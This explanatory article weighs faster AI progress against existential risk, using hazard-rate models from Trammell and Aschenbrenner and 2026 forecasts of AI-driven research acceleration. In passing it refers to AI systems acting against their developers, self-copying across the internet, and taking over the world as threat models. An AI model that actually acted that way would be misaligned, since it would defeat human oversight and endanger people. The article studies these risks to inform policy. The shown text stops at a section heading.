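# Trade-offs between the speed of AI capability growth and existential risk

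## What is being traded against what?

Researchers in economics, philosophy and public policy debate whether building more capable artificial intelligence (AI) sooner makes humanity more or less likely to destroy itself, and how much risk, if any, is worth accepting to get the benefits earlier. The benefits could be very large: higher incomes, new medicines, and perhaps protection against other dangers such as pandemics. Much of the recent work focuses on the danger that people permanently lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, though some authors also count engineered diseases, nuclear war and other dangers from advanced technology.

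Calling this a trade-off assumes that speed is dangerous, which not everyone accepts. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption and calculates how much danger faster growth would justify. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that the trade-off is "typically illusory", because faster technological development usually makes a catastrophe less likely over the long run. If they are right, the people who care most about survival should want faster development. Some of the disagreement arises because authors mean different things by "risk" and "speed".

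### Counting the danger

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild, but an irreversible loss of human control over AI could, even if nobody died immediately.

Risk builds up over time, so researchers usually work with a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per month or per year, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, H, and the chance of surviving the period is e^(−H). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a 1 percent monthly hazard that lasts a year. Twelve months at 0.01 each give an H of 0.12. Humanity then has about an 89 percent chance of getting through the year, which leaves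 an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the later months only add risk if humanity has survived the earlier ones. The gap widens with time. After ten years at the same rate, the cumulative risk is 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the chance of catastrophe is about 70 percent.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, and gives 1 percent a month as its example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. The cap would allow a single company to create about 100,000 times as much risk each year. The estimate for natural disasters is based on a very long record of disasters and on how long other mammal species have lasted. No such record exists for AI,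 so every estimate of its hazard rate relies on judgement.

Danger can come from staying at a level of technology or from moving to a new one. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level. For example, the longer an AI model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Transition risk, which Gan calls "step hazard", comes from the step to a new technology, regardless of how long the world then stays there. Gan's example is training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

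Speed affects state risk and one-off risk differently. Suppose the world spends a year at a level of AI that carries a state risk of 1 percent a month, and that training the next model carries a one-off risk of 5 percent. Spending two years at that level instead raises the total state risk from about 11 percent to about 21 percent. The one-off risk remains 5 percent unless somebody uses the extra year to make the training safer.

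A constant hazard rate, however small, adds up without limit, so the chance of surviving it forever is zero. Anyone who thinks the hazard rate is high today but still hopes for a long future therefore has to believe that it will fall. The time of perils hypothesis is that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit the astronomer Carl Sagan with its famous expression. The philosophers Derek Parfit, in 1984, and Toby Ord, in 2020, stressed its implications for people concerned with the very long run.

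David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects that supporters of the hypothesis have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. If technology has raised the hazard rate so far, they need to explain why that trend should reverse. One possible reason is that richer societies buy more safety. This would produce an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which the hazard rate rises and then falls as wealth grows.

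### Three things called speed

People who say that AI is moving fast may mean that a given capability, such as doing a programmer's whole job, will exist soon (arrival), that stronger capabilities will follow it quickly (takeoff), or that AI is spreading quickly through companies, hospitals and government offices (diffusion).

The AI Futures Project estimates, as Gan reports, that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. The estimate relies on a feedback loop in which models that do AI research speed up work on their successors. The diffusion of these capabilities into actual work could be much slower. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord compared a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) to an exceptionally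 bright graduate who learns quickly but lacks experience and other people's trust. Getting from there to senior-level work might take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

How the three combine probably matters more for safety than any single date. If AI matched human researchers in 2027 and then took ten years to improve much further, governments would have a decade to observe it and respond. If it matched them in 2037 and far surpassed them within six months, governments would have ten more years to prepare, but they would be preparing for something nobody had seen and would have only months to observe it once it arrived.

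A policy can also slow one speed while leaving another unchanged or even raising it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a rule under which American companies keep building but hold each new model back for longer to test it. That would slow diffusion without affecting capability growth inside the companies. A pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers, an option Gan examines, would do roughly the reverse, stopping progress at the frontier (the most advanced systems) and speeding up diffusion. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a similar proposal, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", under which the United States and China would halt frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's columnist expects that existing AI would be enough to drive years of economic growth in the meantime.

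Delaying arrival may make takeoff faster. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence but concedes that computing power could accumulate during one, and that many developers could end up just below the threshold, ready to race when it lifts. A proposal to slow down AI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it would delay arrival or slow takeoff.

### How fast AI is moving now

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the company's own record of pretraining loss for 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The test text came from OpenAI's own code.

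Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) then calculated the change in pace in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out a model that OpenAI had not released. From 2022 until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

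According to OpenAI, its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. The company expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

Still, AI as a whole has not sped up sevenfold. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research more or less at once. If so, the steep slope is partly catch-up and might not last. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though it adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

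The slow years before 2026 are also a misleading baseline. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although almost three years separate them. AI still improved in those years through later stages of training, including the shift to models that reason step by step before answering. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) lists the same limitation, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, another leading AI company, and published its loss curve on December 4.

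METR used a broader measure and got a smaller number in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of work with unusual access to the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

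The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. A speed-up of somewhat less than double seems reasonable for capability in general, though the evidence is also consistent with a considerably larger or smaller one.

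People still run the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 AI agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Even a modest speed-up moved some forecasts a long way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November 10 revision, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo,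 had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The forecasters' methods give dates ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from staff's reports of how much AI helps them gives the middle of 2028. When the forecasters keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate for November, the median is February 2027.

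Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their change of mind, so if METR has overestimated the speed-up, their dates are probably too early. The group has also revised its forecasts sharply in the other direction before. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had just moved its forecast for superintelligence later, to 2034.

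Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, gives somewhat under even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, though Ord did not rule out nine months. That forecast dates from July, before METR's assessment, and uses a more demanding milestone: AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. An AI could meet the AI Futures Project's definition inside a single company well before it met Ord's.

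### Too little time, or too much exposure

If 2027 is possible, there seems to be too little time to prepare. Researchers have to learn how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment) and how to check that they have succeeded. Governments have to write rules and find people able to enforce them. OpenAI expects AI to help with alignment but thinks this work is unlikely to go fast enough to allow pretraining to accelerate as much as it could. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. The same worry motivated the 2026 calls for a coordinated slowdown.

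The opposite intuition is that a slowdown, even one that looks cautious to the people living through it, could raise the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. If the world is already in a time of perils, each additional year there adds risk from existing AI systems and from other threats to civilisation, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare acceleration to cutting a slice out of the hazard curve, because humanity spends less time at dangerous levels of technology and reaches safer ones sooner.

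A year of delay gives safety researchers another year to work but also leaves everyone exposed for another year, so the intuitions for waiting and for hurrying can both be right. The argument for waiting holds only if preparation depends on calendar time, so that faster AI does not also speed up safety research. The argument for hurrying requires that most of the danger is state risk, which accumulates over time, and that a safer level of technology lies ahead.

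## Does moving faster add danger, or shorten the time spent in danger?

The idea that humanity should hurry through a time of perils can be stated mathematically. The first and simplest model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper leaves out governments and safety budgets. In it, the level of technology, A, rises without limit, and the hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on A and never reaches zero. The hazard rate may rise or fall as technology advances, because each level of technology includes some things that add danger, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and others that reduce it, such as the ability to detect new diseases easily.

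### Adding up risk by level instead of by year

In symbols, cumulative risk is

H = ∫ δ(A) dt

One can also add up the same risk over levels of technology. If technology advances at speed v, crossing a small stretch of it, dA, takes a time dt = dA/v. Putting this into the formula gives

H = ∫ [δ(A) / v] dA

As long as technology keeps advancing, the world passes through every level of technology exactly once, whatever the speed. Changing the speed therefore changes how long the world spends at each level, but not which levels contribute to the total risk. Doubling the speed over some stretch halves the risk from that stretch, because the world spends half as long there, and doesn't change the risk from the rest.

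Suppose the world will spend ten years at a level of technology with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, then ten years at a level with a rate of 3 percent, after which the danger is negligible. Cumulative risk is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, and the chance of survival is about 67 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, each level lasts five years, cumulative risk is 0.20, and the chance of survival is about 82 percent.

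People living through this acceleration would face a cumulative risk of 0.20 over the first ten years instead of 0.10, because the more dangerous level would arrive five years early. A forum user called riceissa noticed the same pattern in Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 draft that preceded the joint paper. One of its graphs seemed to show more extinction risk over the first 100 years with faster growth. The argument is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, and in slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down.

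The result also holds only if the world keeps the lead it gains. If the world reached the second level in five years and then waited there until the original timetable caught up, it would spend 15 years at the more dangerous level, and cumulative risk would rise from 0.40 to 0.50. If it instead spent 15 years at the first level and five at the second, cumulative risk would be 0.30. So even in a model where speed itself does no harm, a delay can reduce risk if the world makes up the lost time at a more dangerous level.

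If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration can't change that, but a permanent one might. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If technology grows linearly with time, as 1 + t, the hazard rate falls as 1/(1 + t), and cumulative risk grows without limit. If technology grows as (1 + t)², the hazard rate falls as 1/(1 + t)² and adds up to 1 over all time, which leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving forever.

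Acceleration therefore either helps or changes nothing, but the model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that speeding up on the basis of this model alone would mean acting in the "blind hope" that the trend reverses. They expect a reversal because of a second model, in which richer societies buy more safety.

Faster growth can bring a catastrophe sooner even when it doesn't change the probability that one eventually happens. In one specification in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), AI does nothing to reduce existential risk and the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. When consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate rises linearly, and more steeply if growth is faster. If this continued forever, a catastrophe would be certain at any growth rate, so speed would be irrelevant by Trammell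 and Aschenbrenner's measure. Speed would still matter a great deal to the people involved, because the expected time until the catastrophe is proportional to one over the square root of the growth rate. Doubling growth would shorten that time by about 29 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise note that acceleration can lower the life expectancy of a civilisation that cannot last forever.

When acceleration does help, the gain can be small. In their numerical example, today's hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and rises by 2 percent a year. A sudden leap of ten years in all technology would remove about 0.011 of cumulative risk, making survival about 1.1 percent more likely. If the leap itself added more risk than it removed, it would do more harm than good.

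### When the steps themselves are dangerous

*AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, applies the argument to AI, reasoning that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than 20 means less time exposed to risk. That is correct if the danger builds up in the time between steps. But if each step carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance over ten steps is just under 10 percent, however long they take.

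In the 2019 discussion, riceissa compared the question to whether it is better to walk or run through rain. A person who runs a given distance through falling rain stays drier than one who walks it. If the drops hung motionless, both would hit the same number.

The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how taking a step can itself be dangerous. The United States set off a thermonuclear bomb that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), it yielded 15, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Holding the same test a year later would have produced the same explosion unless somebody had used the year to find the mistake.

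Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover these cases by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of technological development raised to a power, ζ (zeta), as well as on the level of technology. At speed v, the hazard per year is then proportional to v^ζ, while the time needed to cross a given stretch of technology is still proportional to 1/v. Multiplying the two gives the risk from that stretch, which is proportional to v^(ζ−1).

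Doubling the speed halves the total risk over a given stretch of progress if ζ is 0, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and doubles it if ζ is 2. The newsletter's faster timetable is four times as fast as the slower one, so it would cut the risk to a quarter if ζ were 0 and multiply it by four if ζ were 2. The economist Charles Jones's model of AI risk implicitly sets ζ to 1, so speed has no direct effect on cumulative risk in that model.

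### What ζ might be for AI

Nobody has measured ζ for AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because there have been no catastrophes to count. But we can work out what ζ depends on.

Suppose a fixed group of safety researchers checks every new frontier model, and halving the time they spend on a model doubles the risk it poses. If companies release twice as many models a year, each gets half the checking and is twice as dangerous, so the yearly hazard goes up fourfold and ζ is 2. If AI took over the safety work and doubled the group's capacity as well, each model would get as much checking as before and ζ would be 1. If capacity rose by only 41 percent, ζ would be 1.5. The value also depends on how much the checking achieves. If researchers learn almost nothing from extra time with a model, ζ is close to 1 however overworked they are.

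Several arguments from the 2019 discussion imply a high value. One, which riceissa attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits more from extra computing power. If so, whatever speeds up capability research would speed up safety research by less. Wei Dai argues that safe AI is harder to build and gets less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to work on it. OpenAI expects that alignment work will probably not keep up with the fastest possible pretraining, which supports the same conclusion.

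One reply in the discussion was that safety depends on the resources people spend on it, and that a poor and reckless society might waste the extra years gained by delay. That seems right, and it is a reason not to assume that delay always helps. But it doesn't show that AI companies would check their models just as well if they moved twice as fast.

If each safety experiment has to wait for the result of the last, a thousand additional AI researchers may not speed up the work much. ζ would then be high if capability research could avoid this bottleneck, and lower if it had to wait as well. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile *Philip Trammell*, Trammell is studying how much the need to run experiments in sequence holds back research, and how the speed and order of new technologies affect catastrophic risk.

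Protection that covers many projects at once favours speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is monitoring wastewater for signs of a pandemic, which reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way by the same proportion, whether there are two or 20. Guarding against experiments can then take fewer resources if they are done together than if they are done in sequence. They contrast this with safety equipment, which every laboratory needs. Both kinds of protection apply to AI. A service that watched for AI systems copying themselves across the internet could cover ten new models about as well as one, whereas developers have to test each model's behaviour separately. If society could keep up an emergency watch for only a limited time, fitting more of the dangerous steps into that period might push ζ below 1.

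For frontier AI, a value above 1 seems more likely than not, because much of what developers know about a new model comes from studying that model and its predecessor. Whether the value is slightly above 1 or close to 2 matters, but is much less clear.

### The speed with the least risk

AI probably carries both state risk and transition risk. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a blog post on how survival probabilities change over time, predicts that new dangerous technologies will add lasting state risk, and possibly transition risks that come as sudden steps. Going faster then reduces the total state risk but may increase the transition risk.

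Suppose that crossing the next stretch of AI development at today's speed involves a state risk of 0.02 and a transition risk of 0.08, and that ζ is 2 for the transition risk. At m times today's speed, the state risk is 0.02/m, because the stretch takes less time, and the transition risk is 0.08m. The total is

0.02/m + 0.08m

The slope of total risk is −0.02/m² + 0.08, which is zero when m is 0.5, so the safest speed is half of today's, with a total risk of 0.08 instead of 0.10. If state risk is instead 0.08 and transition risk 0.02, the safest speed is double today's and the total is again 0.08.

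| Speed relative to today | Mostly transition risk | Mostly state risk |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.100 | 0.325 |
| Half | 0.080 | 0.170 |
| Today's | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Double | 0.170 | 0.080 |
| Four times | 0.325 | 0.100 |

Both worlds have the same total risk today, so a government could not use an estimate of the total, however good, to decide whether to speed up or slow down. Choosing the right speed lowers the risk by 0.02, while choosing the speed that suits the other world raises it by 0.07.

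The same method works for any ζ above 1. If s is the state risk at today's speed and k the transition risk, the total at m times today's speed is s/m + k·m^(ζ−1). A small increase in speed lowers the total whenever s is greater than (ζ − 1)k. In the world with mostly transition risk, slowing down is therefore safer if ζ is above 1.25, and speeding up is safer if it is below. At ζ = 1.1, the safest speed is about 2.3 times today's, even though four fifths of the current risk is transition risk. Going that fast would lower the total only slightly, from 0.100 to about 0.096. At ζ = 1 or below, going faster always lowers the total, so there is no upper limit on the safest speed.

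Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave this kind of balance more prominence when they revised their paper in December 2025. In the 2024 version, they mostly asked whether acceleration raises or lowers risk, and concluded that it usually lowers it, except when policy fails in extreme ways or speed directly adds danger. That version's formula for transition risk multiplies the effect of speed by the effect of the technology level, so the hazard disappears when progress stops. In the later version, they weighed transition risk against a state risk that remains when progress stops.

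According to a passage from the later version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (here, ζ > 1). The growth rate with the least risk may then be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". This is consistent with the formula above, in which s/m grows without limit as m approaches zero.

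In the new abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, they argue, technological development involves no trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk. This is more careful than the 2024 claim that the trade-off is typically illusory, because it implies that the trade-off is real above that rate. It also shifts the disagreement to the factual question of whether the world is currently above or below that rate. The risk-minimising rate could be high by the standards of economic history and still be well below the current pace of AI.

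Readers have drawn different lessons from the revised paper. In a 2026 lecture published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh interprets the paper as showing that faster growth can raise or reduce existential risk depending on how it affects protection. That seems closer to the mathematics than the view of 2PM, a business publication, which goes too far in concluding that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions and that speed is the only way to reduce exposure. The table shows that slower progress is safer if ζ is 2 and most of the risk comes from the steps, and neither assumption is unusual for AI.

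### Stopping is different from going slowly

If half speed is safer than full speed, a complete stop is sure to be safer still only when the present level of technology carries no risk. Conversely, a dangerous step can be worth avoiding altogether without being worth postponing.

A world might face a state risk of 0.05 percent a year and be able, at any time, to take a single step that carries a transition risk of 5 percent and makes it safe from then on. Taking the step now carries a total risk of 5 percent. Waiting 20 years first raises the total to about 6 percent, because state risk adds about 1 percent over that time. Never taking the step adds no risk at first, but the accumulated state risk exceeds the total for either other option within about 120 years and keeps growing. If the state risk were zero, never taking the step would be by far the safest choice, and taking it now or later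 would carry the same risk.

In the formula, too, slowing down changes the risk at each level but leaves every level in the sum, whereas stopping for good removes all the levels the world would otherwise have reached. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) can say both that complete stagnation is always the safest path when all risk comes from development and that, if development is going to continue, faster may be safer than slower. A temporary pause counts as slowing down. It helps only if something changes during the pause that makes the next step less dangerous, or if it allows the world to decide not to take that step.

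If present technology carries any risk, a permanent stop makes catastrophe certain in their model, because a constant hazard adds up forever. They ask readers to imagine a disaster that returned the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation of the following century. If that century were repeated enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

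This result depends on the hazard rate staying constant after progress stops, which riceissa doubted in 2019. If growth halted for 1,000 years, riceissa argued, the hazard rate would first drop to nearly zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. In a later reply, riceissa roughly estimated the remaining risk, starting from Toby Ord's figure in *The Precipice* of a roughly 19 percent chance of existential catastrophe from human causes within a century. Riceissa then subtracted the risk from unaligned AI and unforeseen dangers, and some of the risk from engineered pandemics, which left between 0.3 and 4 percent.

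One reply was that even a 1 percent risk per century would eventually be fatal. Another was that the 2019 model did leave out experiments that might go wrong (the later formula with ζ includes them), but that most of Ord's risk comes from technology that does not exist yet. If the current hazard rate is about 1 percent a century, mostly from sources such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, halting growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent. Both figures were guesses to illustrate the point.

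Even so, these numbers are less favourable to growth than the reply suggests. A 19 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.21. At 0.8 percent a century, a stagnant world would take about 2,600 years to accumulate that much, even if the growing world became perfectly safe after its one dangerous century. Given these numbers, somebody who cares mainly about the next few hundred years could reasonably prefer to stop growth. The case for continuing depends on giving weight to a much longer future. A comment under the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly argues, without numbers, that if risk is low now and would be very high with advanced AI, staying at the bottom of the "risk mountain" might be better than climbing it.

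The objection is even stronger if safety work continues after growth stops. Suppose the hazard is 0.8 percent in the first century and halves in each century after that. The total over all future time is then 1.6 percent, and stopping is far safer than going through the dangerous century. A participant in the 2019 discussion agreed that the hazard rate in Aschenbrenner's model could fall to zero if the consumer economy stood still while safety research continued. An example in the 2024 paper has the same implication, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it to show how acceleration can backfire. In that example, protection improves over time whatever happens to other technology, and freezing technology leaves a finite cumulative risk and a real chance of surviving forever.

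Their theorem about stagnation still holds despite this objection, because it concerns a world in which the hazard rate stays constant. But it has little bearing on a halt to frontier AI during which researchers keep developing vaccines, governments keep negotiating about nuclear weapons and AI companies keep studying their existing models. It is an equally limited argument for speeding AI up, because it assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

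## Do richer societies buy enough safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard rate to fall eventually because richer societies have more reason to pay for safety. As people get richer, each additional unit of consumption adds less to their welfare. An extra $1,000 a year matters far more to somebody who lives on $2,000 than to somebody who lives on $200,000. Survival also becomes more valuable because there is more to survive for. At some point it becomes worthwhile to give up some consumption to reduce the danger, and the amount worth giving up then keeps growing.

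### From longer lives to human survival

Economists first made this argument about individual deaths. According to Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, Robert Hall and Charles Jones showed in 2007 that, under many standard assumptions, as people grow richer they come to gain more from buying extra days of life than from consuming more each day. Jones's "Life and Growth" (2016) extended this with a model in which researchers can invent either ordinary goods or life-saving ones. As incomes rise, the best policy may be to move so many workers and researchers into saving lives that consumption grows more slowly than it could. The paper also has a simpler "Russian roulette" model, in which every new technology carries some risk of catastrophe. If γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1, society eventually chooses to stop developing technology.

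Aschenbrenner adapted Jones's framework to the survival of humanity in the draft, which became a working paper in 2020. In this model consumption itself creates danger, and the danger depends on totals, because the climate responds to the world's total emissions and not to emissions per person. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

Here C is total consumption, H is total safety goods, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard rate, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. If the economy doubles and its safety share stays the same, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). With ε at 1.2 and β at 1, every doubling raises the hazard rate by 15 percent, so a society that never changed the share would eventually destroy itself.

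If ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer even if the share of people in safety work stays fixed. If ε is moderately larger, the hazard rate can still follow an existential risk Kuznets curve, because society keeps moving people into safety work as it gets richer. But if ε is much larger and research quickly runs into diminishing returns, a catastrophe eventually happens no matter how many people move into safety work. These results don't require people to care much about future generations, because in Aschenbrenner's model the value of life rises with wealth however heavily people discount the future.

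### How much consumption to give up

The 2024 model is simpler. Technology, A, grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people could consume. A planner, standing for society as a whole, chooses the fraction x of this maximum that they actually consume. The rest goes to safety, either as spending (on detecting pandemics, say) or as consumption that people forgo because the planner bans risky kinds of production. The hazard rate is

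δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Level of technology, equal to the most that people could consume | Starts at 2, grows 2 percent a year |
| x | Fraction of that maximum that people consume | The planner's choice |
| δ̄ | Constant that sets the overall level of danger | 0.00012 |
| α | How strongly technology raises the hazard rate | 1 |
| β | How strongly giving up consumption lowers it (not the β of the 2020 model) | 2 |
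| γ | Curvature of utility | 1.5 |
| ρ | Rate at which the planner discounts the future | 2 percent a year |

When β is 2, giving up the first 10 percent of consumption lowers the hazard rate by 19 percent of its original value, and giving up another 10 percentage points lowers it by a further 17 percent of that original value. Returns diminish in this way only if β is above 1.

The model also requires β to be larger than α. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, all the new capacity can go to safety, and with the values in the table the hazard rate halves. If β were no larger than α, the hazard rate could fall only if consumption fell too, and eventually people would have to consume almost nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count that as another way of destroying civilisation.

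While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts cutting x and the hazard rate begins to fall. The economist Nancy Stokey found a similar pattern for pollution in 1998.

### Why γ has to exceed 1

In this model, the hazard rate falls fast enough for long-run survival only if γ is above 1.

The planner gives up consumption until the welfare loss from giving up another 1 percent equals the benefit of the added safety. That 1 percent is proportional to consumption, C, and each unit is worth C^(−γ), so the loss is proportional to C^(1−γ). The benefit is proportional to the hazard rate, δ, multiplied by V, the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy. In the long run, therefore, δ·V must change in proportion to C^(1−γ).

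Suppose γ is 1.5. Each time consumption doubles, the welfare lost by giving up 1 percent of it falls by 29 percent. Welfare also has a ceiling when γ is above 1, so V levels off. The hazard rate then has to fall exponentially, at the same rate as the welfare loss from giving up consumption, so cumulative risk is finite.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), giving up 1 percent of income lowers utility by the same amount at every income, while V grows in proportion to time. The hazard rate then falls only as 1/t, which is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If γ is below 1, the loss of utility from giving up 1 percent grows as people get richer. V grows at the same rate as this loss, so the hazard rate settles at a constant level and a catastrophe is again certain.

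Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics, and cite studies of saving, investment and work that also support a value above 1. But the theorem is about what happens as consumption grows without limit, so γ has to stay above 1 at incomes far beyond any economists have observed.

### The simulation

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and its 75th year is roughly the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take today's hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The simulated rate peaks about 25 years from now at a little under 0.2 percent and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. The sudden ten-year leap described earlier would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

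Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so these numbers are not forecasts. Even so, the simulation shows how slowly growing wealth reduces risk. In the long run the planner cuts x by 1.2 percent a year, and consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year although technology grows by 2 percent. The hazard rate then falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve and the simulation's "time of perils" lasts for centuries. A 65 percent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, and only about 0.03 of that comes before the peak.

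Greater patience would reduce long-run risk more than greater wealth would. With the same parameter values, halving the planner's discount rate lowers the hazard rate in the distant future by about 43 percent, while permanently doubling technology lowers it by about 13 percent. At 2 percent growth, technology takes 35 years to double.

### When new technologies bring the danger

So far the danger has come from the level of technology. When it comes from the steps, and nobody responds to it, acceleration lowers cumulative risk only if ζ, the exponent that links danger to speed, is below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a planner's response changes this condition. Once the planner has started giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

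ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

The limit is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5. It is 1 before the planner has started. A higher γ lowers the limit because deeper cuts in consumption then hurt much more, so the planner responds less to extra danger.

The limit rises because the formula treats all safety effort as shared between current projects, as it would wastewater monitoring. If two experiments run at the same time, a single cut in consumption protects against both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula exaggerates this advantage, and they describe the model as far from a thorough study of transition risk.

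The exaggeration matters a lot for AI. The main reason to expect a ζ of nearly 2 for frontier models was that a fixed group of safety researchers would have to divide its time among more models. Projects would then compete for safety effort instead of sharing it, so a limit of 5 offers little reassurance.

### Is consumption the right thing to give up?

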